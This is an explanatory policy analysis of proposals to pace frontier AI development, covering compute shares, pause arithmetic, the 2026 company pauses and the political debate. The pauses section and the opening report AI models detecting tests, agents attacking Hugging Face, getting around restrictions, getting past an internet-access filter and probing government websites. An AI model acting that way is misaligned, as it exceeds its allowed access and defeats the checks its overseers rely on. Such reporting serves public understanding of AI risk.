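| Amodei: capability thresholds | Training or deployment of models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities | A government agency |

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power but doesn't say where the thresholds should be. These thresholds would have the same problems as other capability triggers, including tests that are too easy and models that detect when they are being tested.

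Auditors could check shares of computing power more objectively, although companies would look for loopholes. For example, a company might count a customer's work as outside use, then buy back the data it produced to train a new model. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

Safety research is harder to police, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The group proposes requiring companies to publish the work. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would then pay for the research alone, while its rivals would also get the results.

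The group regards a risk ceiling as the best option if it works well, since it rewards companies for slowing down only when that reduces the danger. But it depends on judgement more than the other options do. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked.

### How much a cut in computing power slows research

Large cuts in research computing may buy less time than one would expect. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the pace of progress as

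pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where F is the capability already reached, φ(F) is how productive research is with models of that capability, K is the company's total computing power, x is the share spent on improving models, and ε sets how strongly the pace responds to computing power. Gan uses ε = 1/2, so halving the share cuts the pace only to 71% of what it was.

In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed spends 50% of its computing power on improving models, and its total computing power doubles every six months. It takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares would leave 5% for improving models, and the group assumes that safety work would contribute as much progress as another 5%. Cutting the effective share from 50% to 10% lowers the pace to √(0.1/0.5), or 45%, of full speed. The 18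 months would then become 40 if the company's computing power stayed fixed. Because it keeps growing, this rough calculation gives only about 28 months, so the 80% cut adds about ten months.

### What a year or two is worth

Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, that is three to six doublings. Suppose models become dangerous when they can do tasks that take people 128 hours, and today's best model can do 16-hour tasks. The remaining three doublings would take a year at that pace. To gain an extra year, developers would have to slow to one doubling every eight months.

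| Delay | Doublings avoided at 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 weeks | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 60 to 90 days | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| 1 year | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 years | 6.0 | 3.4 |

An extra year would be enough time for New York's RAISE Act to take effect after being signed, and two years would be enough to reach Illinois's first audits. Even two years is less than half of the 51 months between the proposal of the EU's AI Act and its first duties for general-purpose models.

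Delaying AI development by a year would postpone about one halving of the error rate on MMMU-Pro and two to four doublings in computer use. But a limit on training would not prevent every gain, because better software around a model can raise its visual scores without new training, as *ResVision* found on BabyVision.

A slowdown helps only if people use the extra time to prepare. If a safeguard takes 18 months to build and the dangerous model is 12 months away, a team that starts now will finish six months late. Delaying the model by a year would let that team finish six months early, but if the team also put off starting by a year, it would still finish six months late.

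Amodei would use the time to study and test current models. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers.

Slowing down can also add risk. Gan separates the risk of training a more capable model from the risk of having one in use, which builds up every month. A slowdown leaves the training risk unchanged and adds months of risk from use, so it reduces the total only if safety improves enough in the meantime.

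A company could also fund more safety work by serving fewer customers, without delaying any new model. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption, so the result is not a forecast. Whether serving fewer customers is cheaper than slowing research depends on how much computing power already goes to research. Gan notes that, according to one leading developer's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power goes to uses other than serving paying customers, and at that level slowing research would be cheaper.

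### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work during the year, and in some cases the government made them do it.

| When | Company | Reason | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By July | Anthropic | US export controls | All access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Several weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for models close to release | Two weeks |
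| August | Anthropic | Apparently, break-ins by its models during hacking tests | Outside hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Agents that got around restrictions | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | No announced end |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its instructions | The model's planned October release | Shelved |
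| November | Anthropic | Better security and alignment, with no incident behind it | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its training, although its largest planned run also stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI had announced a wider pause by 25 September, after an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

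OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. It doesn't appear to have announced that it had resumed, but it launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eight weeks later, which suggests that the pause had at least partly ended.

These cases show that a company can stop within days once it decides to. Noticing the problem can take longer. OpenAI took about a week to find that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. In most of these cases, the companies also decided for themselves what to stop and when to start again.

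The pauses are weak evidence about the effects of an industry-wide slowdown, because rivals carried on. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its next model. METR's November update still showed software horizons doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a two-week pause is about an eighth of a doubling, which is far too little to detect when the estimate for a single model can be wrong by a factor of two.

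Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a problem in which each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but one that slows alone loses customers and influence to the rest. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also won't use it to improve its successors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate and wants development to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, while six of the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei wants in law would add up to 12 to 18 months. Even the longer waits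 could delay progress by less than their total length, because a company can keep doing research with its previous model while it waits.

### The case against slowing down

Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted by the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Yet his administration has delayed individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to postpone the full launch of GPT-5.6 and restrict some versions after officials examined its capabilities. ARI, a US advocacy group, complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly blocks releases on "unspecified criteria".

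Blocking a release protects the public from misuse of that model, but its developer can still use it to build the next one. Elon Musk thinks that under voluntary pacing, companies could likewise withhold new abilities from the public but are unlikely to slow their research, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns. Such a slowdown would add little if each company reliably held back its dangerous models. But a company has to recognise the danger first, and it bears all the losses from waiting while most of the benefit goes to other people.

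Many opponents of a slowdown cite China as their main objection. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. A slowdown in the United States alone could therefore provide about a year at most, and the second of Amodei's two years would require China's cooperation.

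The group also argues that racing may not preserve America's lead. American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a hostile government, so China could obtain a superhuman model soon after an American company trained it. A company that slowed down and improved its security first might end up further ahead.

Open-weight models also limit the benefit of a slowdown. They trail the best closed models by months, so a pause at the frontier can postpone more dangerous abilities but can't keep existing ones out of public hands for long. If closed developers paused for a year, open-weight models would probably catch up before the year ended. A slowdown would have to cover open-weight developers too, at least above some level of capability.

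Slowing AI development could also delay its benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay would mean more deaths. Supporters of pacing reply that people could keep using existing models. IFP, an American think tank, proposes setting thresholds for risky automated research and encouraging companies that pass one to move people and computing power into applications or safety. But advocates of this approach admit in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially if governments regulate badly.

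Others suspect the motives behind such proposals. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect Anthropic from newcomers, and questions how independent Anthropic's preferred evaluators are. Amodei would apply the law only to the leading companies, which answers part of this objection. But a start-up that grew large enough to challenge them would still face the same costs, under rules the established companies would have helped write.

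### Agreements without a speed limit

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. These measures could later help check whether companies comply with a limit on the pace of AI development, although the accord doesn't appear to set one.

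The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already made a similar objection to Amodei's plan for evaluators. Amodei compares evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. Access has also proved harder to arrange than the companies promised. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the companies for letting evaluators in but finds that they don't give evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

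Also in September, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on AI. IFP recommends that the two governments use the dialogue to agree on how to manage rapid progress and to prepare ways of checking compliance. An incident channel could stop a runaway agent from causing a diplomatic crisis, but it wouldn't slow either country's research.

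Amodei's plan may make such an agreement harder to reach. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts Chinese access to advanced chips. China's state-run *Global Times* called his September proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Supporters of chip controls could answer that a larger American lead leaves more room to slow down, but China has little reason to help the United States extend its lead.

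Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further by outlawing AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A law may be more likely to pass in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Trump could veto it.

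A speed limit would also have to go through the same slow process as any other law. If Congress took 18 months to pass one and bring it into force, software horizons would double four or five times in the meantime. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government and companies to try audits and small safety shares now, so that a stricter limit could start quickly if Congress or the president decided on one.
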